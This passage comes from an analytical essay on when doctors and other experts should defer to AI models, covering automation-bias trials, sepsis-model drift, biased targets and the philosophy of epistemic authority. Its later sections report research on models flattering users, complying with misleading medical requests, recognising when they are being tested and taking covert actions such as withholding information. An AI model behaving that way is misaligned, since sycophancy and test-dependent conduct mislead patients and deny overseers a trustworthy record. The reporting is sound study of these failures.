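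*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. Each received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

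The researchers call this a nudge, but it also gave the physicians new information. The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models from different families, so it was in effect a second opinion on which answers to doubt. The improvement is therefore less surprising, and would probably shrink if all the models made the same mistake.

### A model that gets steadily worse

Real systems also fail after working well for a long time. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with recorded heart sounds. They asked 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but its advice was correct for 90% of the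 first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI system's answer before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the system's. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. Many proposals for safe medical AI recommend it because a person who has already formed a view should be harder to mislead.

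Answering before seeing the AI system's answer did not help. Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the participants who answered first got 52% right after seeing the system's answer, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start. The first answers of the answer-first group had not become less accurate during the experiment, so these participants were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had deteriorated. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

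Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to blame themselves for disagreements. Blaming themselves would have been reasonable in any single case. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the system is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds in a disagreement are 0.96 × 0.2 to 0.04 × 0.8, or 6 to 1 in the system's favour.

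The mistake was to treat each disagreement separately. On the same assumptions, the doctor and the system should disagree on about 22% of recordings (0.192 + 0.032 = 0.224). If the system were wrong every time, they would disagree whenever the doctor was right, which is 80% of the time. A doctor who counted the disagreements would therefore have strong evidence of a fault without knowing the right answer for any recording. The fault might be in the doctor's hearing, but either way somebody should investigate.

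The results from the last block are open to some doubt because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, which may have confused participants. The system's performance always declined in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. However, they had quiet rooms, good headphones and unlimited replays, which are better listening conditions than most doctors have.

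### Advice on questions with no right answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Experts also make choices that have no right answer, such as how to measure success or which people to include in a study. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) tested whether experts leave those choices to AI. In the trial, 50 professional analysts received data from a fictional farming cooperative and were asked whether the cooperative should expand or end an advice service for its members.

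The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they had to make before reaching a recommendation: whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use, whether to assess all the members' farms or only those enrolled in the service, and whether to give large farms more weight. Each choice had two defensible options. Unknown to the analysts, a coin toss had decided which one the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it.

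The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still agree with a coin toss half the time, so 86% does not mean that the agent settled 86% of the choices. If it settled a share *s* and analysts decided the rest independently, then

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2 = 0.86,

which gives *s* = 0.72. The agent's leaning therefore decided about 72% of the choices.

Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other one, so analysts don't follow an agent only because they have no preference and see no reason to argue. The agent's leanings on the four choices also strongly influenced the result. Those leanings were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the analysts explained their choices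 afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The analysts had no evidence that the agent's choice was wrong, so calling this automation bias would be misleading. Accepting the choice did not make any single analysis less accurate. But the cooperative had asked for an expert's judgement and mostly got an arbitrary choice, which nobody could have detected from the report. If many analysts use the same agent, their reports may also agree only because the agent tends to make the same choice.

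The agent was still useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. A firm that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would make more errors.

The trial was small and used a single invented problem. According to KIberblick, the researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points in a randomised trial is too large to attribute to the late registration, but the effect may be smaller among analysts who know the data well and have to defend their choices to a client.

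Kentucky's bail judges, unlike the analysts, knew where their advice came from, yet Albright found that adding a recommendation to an unchanged risk score shifted their decisions. A hospital that tests a model displaying a probability therefore cannot assume that doctors will make the same decisions when it displays "recall" instead, even though the model is equally accurate.

### Whether experts lose their skill

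Experts can catch a model's mistakes only while they can still do the task themselves. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that this ability may fade quickly. They studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to mark possible bowel growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. Doctors still did some procedures without the AI, and the researchers compared these with procedures from the three months before it was introduced.

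| | Colonoscopies | Growths that could become cancer found in |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% of patients |
| After, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that the doctors had grown used to the markings and become less attentive without them.

Critics pointed out that the study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The clinics' workload rose from 795 procedures to 1,382 between two periods of equal length, and busy doctors may find fewer growths. The last row of the table also shows that these doctors found fewer growths with AI than they had before it arrived, although an analysis of 43 trials cited by Knowable Magazine concluded that colonoscopy with AI reveals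 more. Loss of skill cannot easily explain that result, but a heavier workload or healthier patients could.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have just been paying less attention, which they might correct within days if the system were withdrawn. To tell lost skill from reduced attention, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for about a year, test them all without it, and test them again some weeks later. Until then, the Polish study is a reason for hospitals to measure their doctors' unaided performance from time to time, but it is weak evidence that AI has already damaged that performance.

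### What makes an expert's review effective

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether a reviewer helps. The person and the model together should be more accurate than the model alone, or at least no less accurate than the person alone. Their participants failed the first test when the system worked well, scoring 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time. When the system worked badly, they failed the second test too, because they were less accurate with it than people working alone.

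How good a reviewer has to be to improve on a model's verdicts depends on how often the model is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with these rates checked yes-or-no verdicts and reversed every one they disagreed with, they would improve overall accuracy only if the model was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

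| Per 1,000 verdicts | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 70% of the time | 132 | 70 | +62 |
| Model right 95% of the time | 22 | 95 | −73 |

When the model is right about 81% of the time, reviewers on balance neither improve its decisions nor make them worse. A reviewer who improved decisions last year can therefore add nothing, or do harm, after the model is upgraded, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

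Reviewers also need the means to act on what they notice. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that clinicians should know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. A radiologist who has 16 seconds for a scan lacks the time, even if hospital policy gives her the final decision. But Schlicker's participants met nearly all of these conditions and lacked only an accurate understanding of how well the system was working, which was enough to make them fail.

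Designers often have the model explain its answers to help users judge them. An explanation can expose a bad argument, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the steps a language model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that users take them as a sign of understanding. It calls for developers to stop showing users such reasons. The paper contains no experiment, and its proposal goes too far for work in which users can check the steps, such as a calculation. Its warning applies more strongly to a doctor who can judge an explanation only by whether it sounds right.

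In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts in the group more often split the task into parts, which are easier to check, and examined the agent's work on each. They completed less of the test as a result, so an employer who counted only finished tasks would have ranked them below people whose answers were wrong.

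For choices with no right answer, the Anthropic researchers suggest that an agent ask for the user's view first or present the best case for each side. Asking first looks doubtful, because analysts who had taken a side often abandoned it and cognitive forcing failed with heart sounds. Turner prefers that analysts explain each choice and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An agent can do this with little effort, since four two-way choices give only 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis. If 15 of them favour expanding the service, it hardly matters who made the choices, but if only eight do, the board should know that the conclusion depends on those choices.

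Hospitals can also monitor models for failure themselves instead of relying on individual doctors, who see too few cases to notice it. Over ten cases, a system that is right 96% of the time has about a 66% chance of making no mistakes, and one that has slipped to 90% still has a 35% chance. Over 1,000 cases, the same drop in accuracy raises the expected number of mistakes from 40 to 100, which anyone with the records would notice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by a scholar named Price, in which regulators would test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians and experts would later audit random samples of its work.

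Cognitive forcing is also best used on a random sample of cases. In the heart-sound trial, it recorded what participants thought before the AI system influenced them, though it did not make them more accurate. A hospital that asked its doctors for an independent first answer in, say, one case in 20 could track how often they and the model disagree, and later find out which was right. The doctors would also get some practice at working alone.

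## Where a model's track record stops being a guide

When a hospital lets a model settle a diagnosis because it has been right more often than the doctors, the hospital assumes the model will remain more accurate. That assumption fails if the new cases, the question or the model differ from those in the record in ways that affect accuracy. Human experts' records can become unreliable for the same reasons. Doctors move to hospitals with different patients, tell people what they want to hear and respond to bad incentives. A flaw in a model's record is therefore a reason to prefer the expert only if that flaw affects the expert's record less.

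### Different patients

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is now used on. The simplest kind is a change in how common a disease is. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of people who have the disease and 90% of those who don't.

| Per 1,000 people | 10% are ill | 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 99 |
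| Positive results that are right | 50% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both places, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not learn that a positive result is much less likely to be correct in one than in the other.

The best-known example comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis,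 even though it raised an alert in 18% of stays.

Distribution shift explains only part of that gap, because Epic and the University of Michigan team were partly measuring different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, points out that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in.

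Comparisons that hold the definition fixed are better evidence of shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. The mix of patients can also change within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when COVID-19 arrived. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the rise was probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

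Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site, but results still differed a great deal between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. With alerts set to catch that share of cases, 13% of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 20% at MetroHealth in Ohio. MetroHealth's figure was higher even though sepsis was less than half as common there, because the model raised false alarms for only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% of Michigan's.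 A hospital therefore cannot predict how well the model will perform just by adjusting for its own sepsis rate.

As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

Doctors face the same problem when they move from a specialist clinic, where chest pain often means heart disease, to a general practice, where it usually does not. A doctor may notice that the patients are different, but a model can sometimes do that too, so the difference between them is one of degree. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of scoring them.

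### The wrong target

A model can have an excellent record of predicting something other than what its users care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year, because insurers record costs precisely and sick people usually cost more.

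The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by about $1,800 a year in these data, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care. The scores therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients, even though they predicted costs accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had an equal chance of qualifying, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

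More testing against costs would not have revealed the problem, and better cost predictions would not have fixed it. Doctors corrected little of it, although they had the patients' records and made many of the final decisions. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have made it 26.9%.

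People also pursue the wrong targets. When New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons' patients, surgeons could improve their figures by avoiding very sick patients. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that this happened, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. A surgeon's published record could therefore improve without any change in skill.

This difference is also one of degree, and it may favour the model, because a model's target is easier to change than a surgeon's motives. Developers have to write the target down, so outsiders with access to the data can check it and try another. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new model to predict chronic illness instead of cost, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a cost model trained on the same patients.

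### When good treatment hides the danger

In the 1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem with one of the models, which produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

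That was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Suppose that 20% of such patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care. The records contain only the 5%, so a model trained on them will rate asthma patients as safer than the average patient, of whom about 11% died. Testing it on more old records will confirm the prediction, because those patients also had intensive care. The model correctly estimates

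P(death, given asthma and the usual care),

but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

P(death, given asthma and no hospital care).

In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana notes that the same model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

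The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers assumed these had learned the asthma pattern as well. They could have corrected for asthma, but they did not know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might have received unusually intensive care too. So the researchers chose a simpler, less accurate formula for use with patients.

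Caruana and colleagues later built a model that gives each factor its own curve, which doctors can inspect and redraw. On 14,199 pneumonia patients it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they tried. It too rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Readable models make such patterns easier to find, but a doctor still has to recognise that a pattern is wrong, and would probably miss a false one that looked plausible.

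A model can also affect its own record once it is in use. In the 2026 test of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, so that a false alarm would be counted as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. However, the hospitals were already getting alerts from the old version, so a before-and-after comparison would miss any inflation that both versions caused.

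The early twentieth-century physician who spread typhoid with his hands made a similar mistake, since his treatment of patients affected whether his predictions came true. But a doctor who saw asthma patients recover would usually know that they had been in intensive care, and would know from medical school why. A model fitted only to a table without a column for treatment cannot learn either fact from its data, so it differs in kind from a human expert. The difference is smaller for a language model, which was trained on textbooks that explain why asthma is dangerous.

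### Failing on nearby cases

Passing a medical exam is good evidence of a doctor's competence partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can answer hard questions about a disease can usually also tell when none of the suggested answers is right. The gaps in a language model's abilities are much harder to predict.

In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the Japanese medical licensing exam, including OpenAI's GPT-5 at 96.3%. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave GPT-5 and four older or smaller models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose one of the remaining wrong answers between 62% and 81% of the time,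 and GPT-5 did so most often.

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, getting 83% right with an average confidence of 81%. After the change, it got only 19% right, but its average confidence was still 69%. Its good calibration did not carry over to almost identical questions. Mistral's small open model was even more overconfident, picking a wrong answer three times in four with an average confidence above 99%.

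The test is somewhat unfair. If a question describes a patient fully but the right answer is missing from the list, the information is not really insufficient, so a model might reasonably reject the "insufficient information" option and pick the closest alternative. An option labelled "none of these" would have made the test cleaner. But this flaw would not explain why a model was still so confident in its wrong answer.

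*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) reports similar fragility in some medical models that read images. Reversing the order of the answers changed their scores by up to 20 points. However, Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, used a test of telling Alzheimer's disease from depression to argue that a model's confidence can carry some useful information. Nazzal also compared several GPT models and found that the newer or stronger ones were not always better at being more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Models later than GPT-5 may well handle missing answers better, but a hospital should test for that rather than infer it from a higher exam score.

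Human skill is uneven too, as with anaesthetists in rare emergencies. But colleagues can usually guess which cases an anaesthetist will find difficult, because rare and complicated cases are harder for everyone. Reversing a list of answers can make a question harder for a language model, though not for a person. An exam score is therefore a different kind of evidence about untested cases for a language model than for a doctor.

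### Advice that pleases the asker

If the people who rate a language model's answers during training prefer ones that agree with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Shan Chen and colleagues tested for this in *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025). They asked five language models to write misleading medical advice, such as a note telling people to avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, and the models could match the two names when asked, but some still complied with every such request. The models refused much more often when told that they could refuse and should recall the relevant facts first.

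Experts can also approve answers that contain mistakes. Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, had senior surgeons rate five models' answers to 15 difficult cases, then showed them reference answers and let them revise their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. A model trained or tested on the first ratings would have got credit for mistakes the surgeons missed, though the net change is small and some surgeons may have deferred to the reference answers.

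Most tests use neutrally worded questions, but a doctor might ask, "This is pneumonia, isn't it?" Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time when the prompt leaves out the doctor's view. Suppose also that when the prompt includes that view, the model switches to the doctor's answer in half the cases where it would otherwise disagree.

| | Doctor is right | Doctor is wrong |
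|---|---|---|
| Model agrees, asked neutrally | 90% | 10% |
| Model agrees after hearing the doctor's view | 95% | 55% |
| Model disagrees after hearing the doctor's view | 5% | 45% |

Agreement from the neutral model multiplies the odds that the doctor is right by 9. If the model has been given the doctor's view, agreement multiplies them by only 95/55, or about 1.7. A doctor who was 70% sure should become 95% sure in the first case but only 80% sure in the second. Disagreement is equally informative in both cases, since it divides those odds by 9. A doctor who wants a useful second opinion should therefore ask without revealing their own, but should still take disagreement seriously if the model has already been given their view.

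Doctors also give in to the people they advise. In a 2005 experiment by Richard Kravitz and colleagues, actors visited doctors and described a mild reaction to stress, for which the benefit of antidepressants is doubtful. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 10% of the actors who did not ask for medicine and to 55% of those who asked for a particular brand. Doctors and models therefore differ in degree, but this tendency is easier to measure in a model. A hospital can give the model each case twice in separate sessions, with opposite opinions attached, and count how often the answer changes.

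### Behaving differently in a test

A model's test record is a poor guide if the model can tell that it is being tested and acts differently when it is not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

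A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to its task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing the tests. More tests of the same kind would not settle the question, because the model might recognise those as well.

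These experiments test honesty and obedience, not medical accuracy. They matter most for language models that act on their own, such as by managing a patient's referrals. They matter less for a scoring formula or a mammography system, which gives the same output for the same input whoever is watching.

People nearly always know when they are being examined. Michael Barnett and colleagues reported in 2017 that slightly fewer patients died after admission to American hospitals during weeks of unannounced inspections than in the surrounding weeks (7.03% compared with 7.21%). People and models again differ only in degree, and the remedy for both is to watch ordinary work. A hospital can run a model silently on real patients before anyone acts on its output. The four health systems ran Epic's old model silently after they had replaced it.

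### The same name on a different model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened other safeguards against flattery. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

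Anyone who had carefully tested GPT-4o the week before an update had a record of a model that was no longer running. An old record can also make a new version look worse than it is. A hospital that rejected Epic's sepsis model because of the 2021 study would be wrong to assume that the second version is equally poor.

Human experts also change, through training, age or fatigue, but seldom overnight and never in every hospital at once. A supplier can replace a model with a different one under the same name, everywhere overnight, without telling the staff who use it. This difference in kind is one of the easiest to manage. A hospital can insist on a fixed version and, if the supplier changes it, rerun the same 500 old cases and compare the answers. The same test would be less reliable for a radiologist, who would remember some of the scans.

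### What a usable record must contain

A record should identify the exact version of the model, any local tuning, the score at which it raised an alert, and the dates of the cases. Dates matter even if the model stays the same. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. When researchers applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more of every 11 patients with sepsis, and raised seven more false alarms for every 89 patients without sepsis, than it had in the earlier period.

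The record also has to describe the patients and count each kind of error separately. Lange's advice not to defer to a model outside its validated domain is of little use unless someone has recorded that domain. The record should also define what was counted. At the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores came within four hours before sepsis began. The first figure is useful for deciding which patients to watch, and the second for deciding whether a nurse should respond to an alert immediately.

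A model's track record should also state how the researchers decided what the right answer was and what treatment the patients had received in the meantime. It should state whether the model gave its answers in a test or in ordinary use, and whether it was given the user's opinion first. These details are easy to leave out. For a decision about deference, the record should also cover human experts on the same cases and show who was right when they and the model disagreed. Few doctors have a personal record that would meet these standards, so a hospital that demands one only from the model may end up rejecting a model with known faults and relying on doctors whose faults are unknown.

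Finally, the test should include enough local cases. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases, a test with 100 sepsis cases will measure that rate to within about ten percentage points. At MetroHealth, where 1.8% of the visits in the study involved sepsis, collecting 100 cases would take about 5,600 visits. A large hospital can see that many patients within weeks, but a small one may need years, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

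Small hospitals can use other hospitals' results, but an average of them may not describe any one hospital well. Patel and colleagues pooled results for five Epic models and, for each model, attribute at least 93% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Results from similar hospitals would be a better guide. Epic's second sepsis model did best in the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, and worst in the two large academic centres, where patients tended to develop sepsis later and had more complicated illnesses. A small community hospital would therefore learn more from MetroHealth's figures than from Michigan's.

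## Whether a model can be an expert and who answers for its errors

Patients can rarely follow their cardiologist's reasoning, and nobody thinks them foolish for taking the advice anyway. A doctor who takes a model's advice seems to be in the same position, except that a patient can demand an explanation from a careless cardiologist, complain to the licensing board or sue, and none of these would make sense against a model. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters, and lawmakers have had to decide who should answer for a model's errors.

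### Deferring to reasoning nobody can follow

A model is opaque to people who cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Ross defends deferring to some opaque models, starting from a 1985 argument by the philosopher John Hardwig. Hardwig argued that it can be rational for a layperson to believe an expert even if the layperson has not done the expert's research, could not do it competently and cannot judge the evidence it produced. This is because the layperson can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons.

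Ross turns this into three conditions for using an opaque model when much is at stake:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the opaque one.
- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model well enough in the time available.

Ross accepts that many models already in use may fail these conditions. For example, a hospital choosing a pneumonia model could not have justified an opaque one, because Caruana's readable model was no less accurate. But the first condition seems too strict. It would rule out an AI system for reading mammograms, even one that found many more cancers, because German radiologists already read hundreds of thousands of them. It is more useful to ask, as Ross later does, whether a transparent process could do the task equally well.

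Ross argues that patients trust doctors because medical boards license them and can take the licence away. Ross sees transparency mainly as a sign that a model is trustworthy, so good institutions could make up for a lack of it. But medical boards earned their reputation over a long time, and AI is too new for that. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a model's history in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. That does not work, because a hundred passes through the same 1,000 scans do not test the model on any new patients.

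Defenders of opaque models also point out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies moods. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. These examples show that careful testing can matter more than an explanation. But a drug is not an expert, so the examples support treating a model like a well-tested drug and using it only for the purposes researchers have tested.

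The philosopher Rico Hauswald redefines epistemic authority so that models can qualify. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that the usual definition requires an authority to have beliefs and testify to them, and that present models probably do neither. Hauswald counts anything as an epistemic authority if it indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. The definition does reduce authority to reliability, but reliability may be all a doctor needs when deciding whether to believe a diagnosis.

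### What an expert has that a model may lack

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, argues that high accuracy does not make a system an expert, because experts must also understand their subject and show intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. However, a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, adds that an AI system alone can have only "weak authority", and only in certain contexts.

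The claim about intellectual abilities was easier to accept in 2024 than after Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, though it still applies to a scoring formula. Understanding helps a doctor mainly when circumstances change. A doctor who understands pneumonia would not send asthma patients home on the grounds that earlier ones had done well in intensive care. When circumstances have not changed, the system that is right more often is the better guide, whether or not it understands anything. Combining human and AI judgment does not always improve decisions, since people working with AI have on average done slightly worse than the better of the two alone.

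Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning, AI that uses neural networks with many layers. They can rely on a mercury thermometer because it works by a law-like physical process, and on a simulation because it follows a procedure based on theory. They can rely on a colleague because they may presume that experts follow good practice and are honest. Duede argues that neither sort of reason applies to deep learning, because scientists do not have the same relation to whatever happens inside the network.

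In Duede's view, a good test record does not fill this gap. Networks that score equally well on a test can behave very differently in use, and there may be too many kinds of rare case for any test to cover. If 300 rare conditions each affect one patient in 10,000, together they affect 3% of patients, so a test on 1,000 patients would include about 30 patients with a rare condition. But each condition would have a 90% chance of not appearing in the test. The test would therefore measure how well the model does on rare conditions as a group but provide almost no evidence about most of them individually.

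Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but that philosophers need a new account of why. A hospital can reduce the problem by continuing to check the model's results after introducing it, because the record will gradually include more of the rare conditions. Most doctors have never seen many of those conditions either, although they may have read about them.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, is more concerned with trust. Many philosophers distinguish trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. Members of large research teams can't check all of each other's work, so they have to trust that their colleagues followed accepted procedures, recorded the results truthfully and took acceptable risks. Instruments cause no difficulty as long as some trustworthy person understands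 each one and takes responsibility for it. But nobody fully understands how an opaque network reaches its results, so nobody can take responsibility for it in that way, and the network cannot take responsibility for itself.

Koskinen's argument also weakens Ross's comparison. A cardiologist's reasoning is opaque to the patient, but other cardiologists can go through the notes and find a mistake. A large network may be opaque to everyone, including its builders.

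In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026, listed on PhilPeople), the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both black boxes that non-experts can blindly trust in the same way. In a talk at the Collège de France, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to presenting such systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. This wording can affect who gets the blame, because a hospital that attributes a diagnosis to the model may seem to have no diagnosis of its own to defend.

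### Trusting the people who tested it

Koskinen's critics often cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions although nobody can fully explain how it makes them. In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann argues that this is reasonable because researchers have tested AlphaFold2 and shown that it is reliable for particular purposes, and other scientists can trust them to have tested it properly. Science still needs trust between people, but the testers can earn that trust without understanding how the network works internally.

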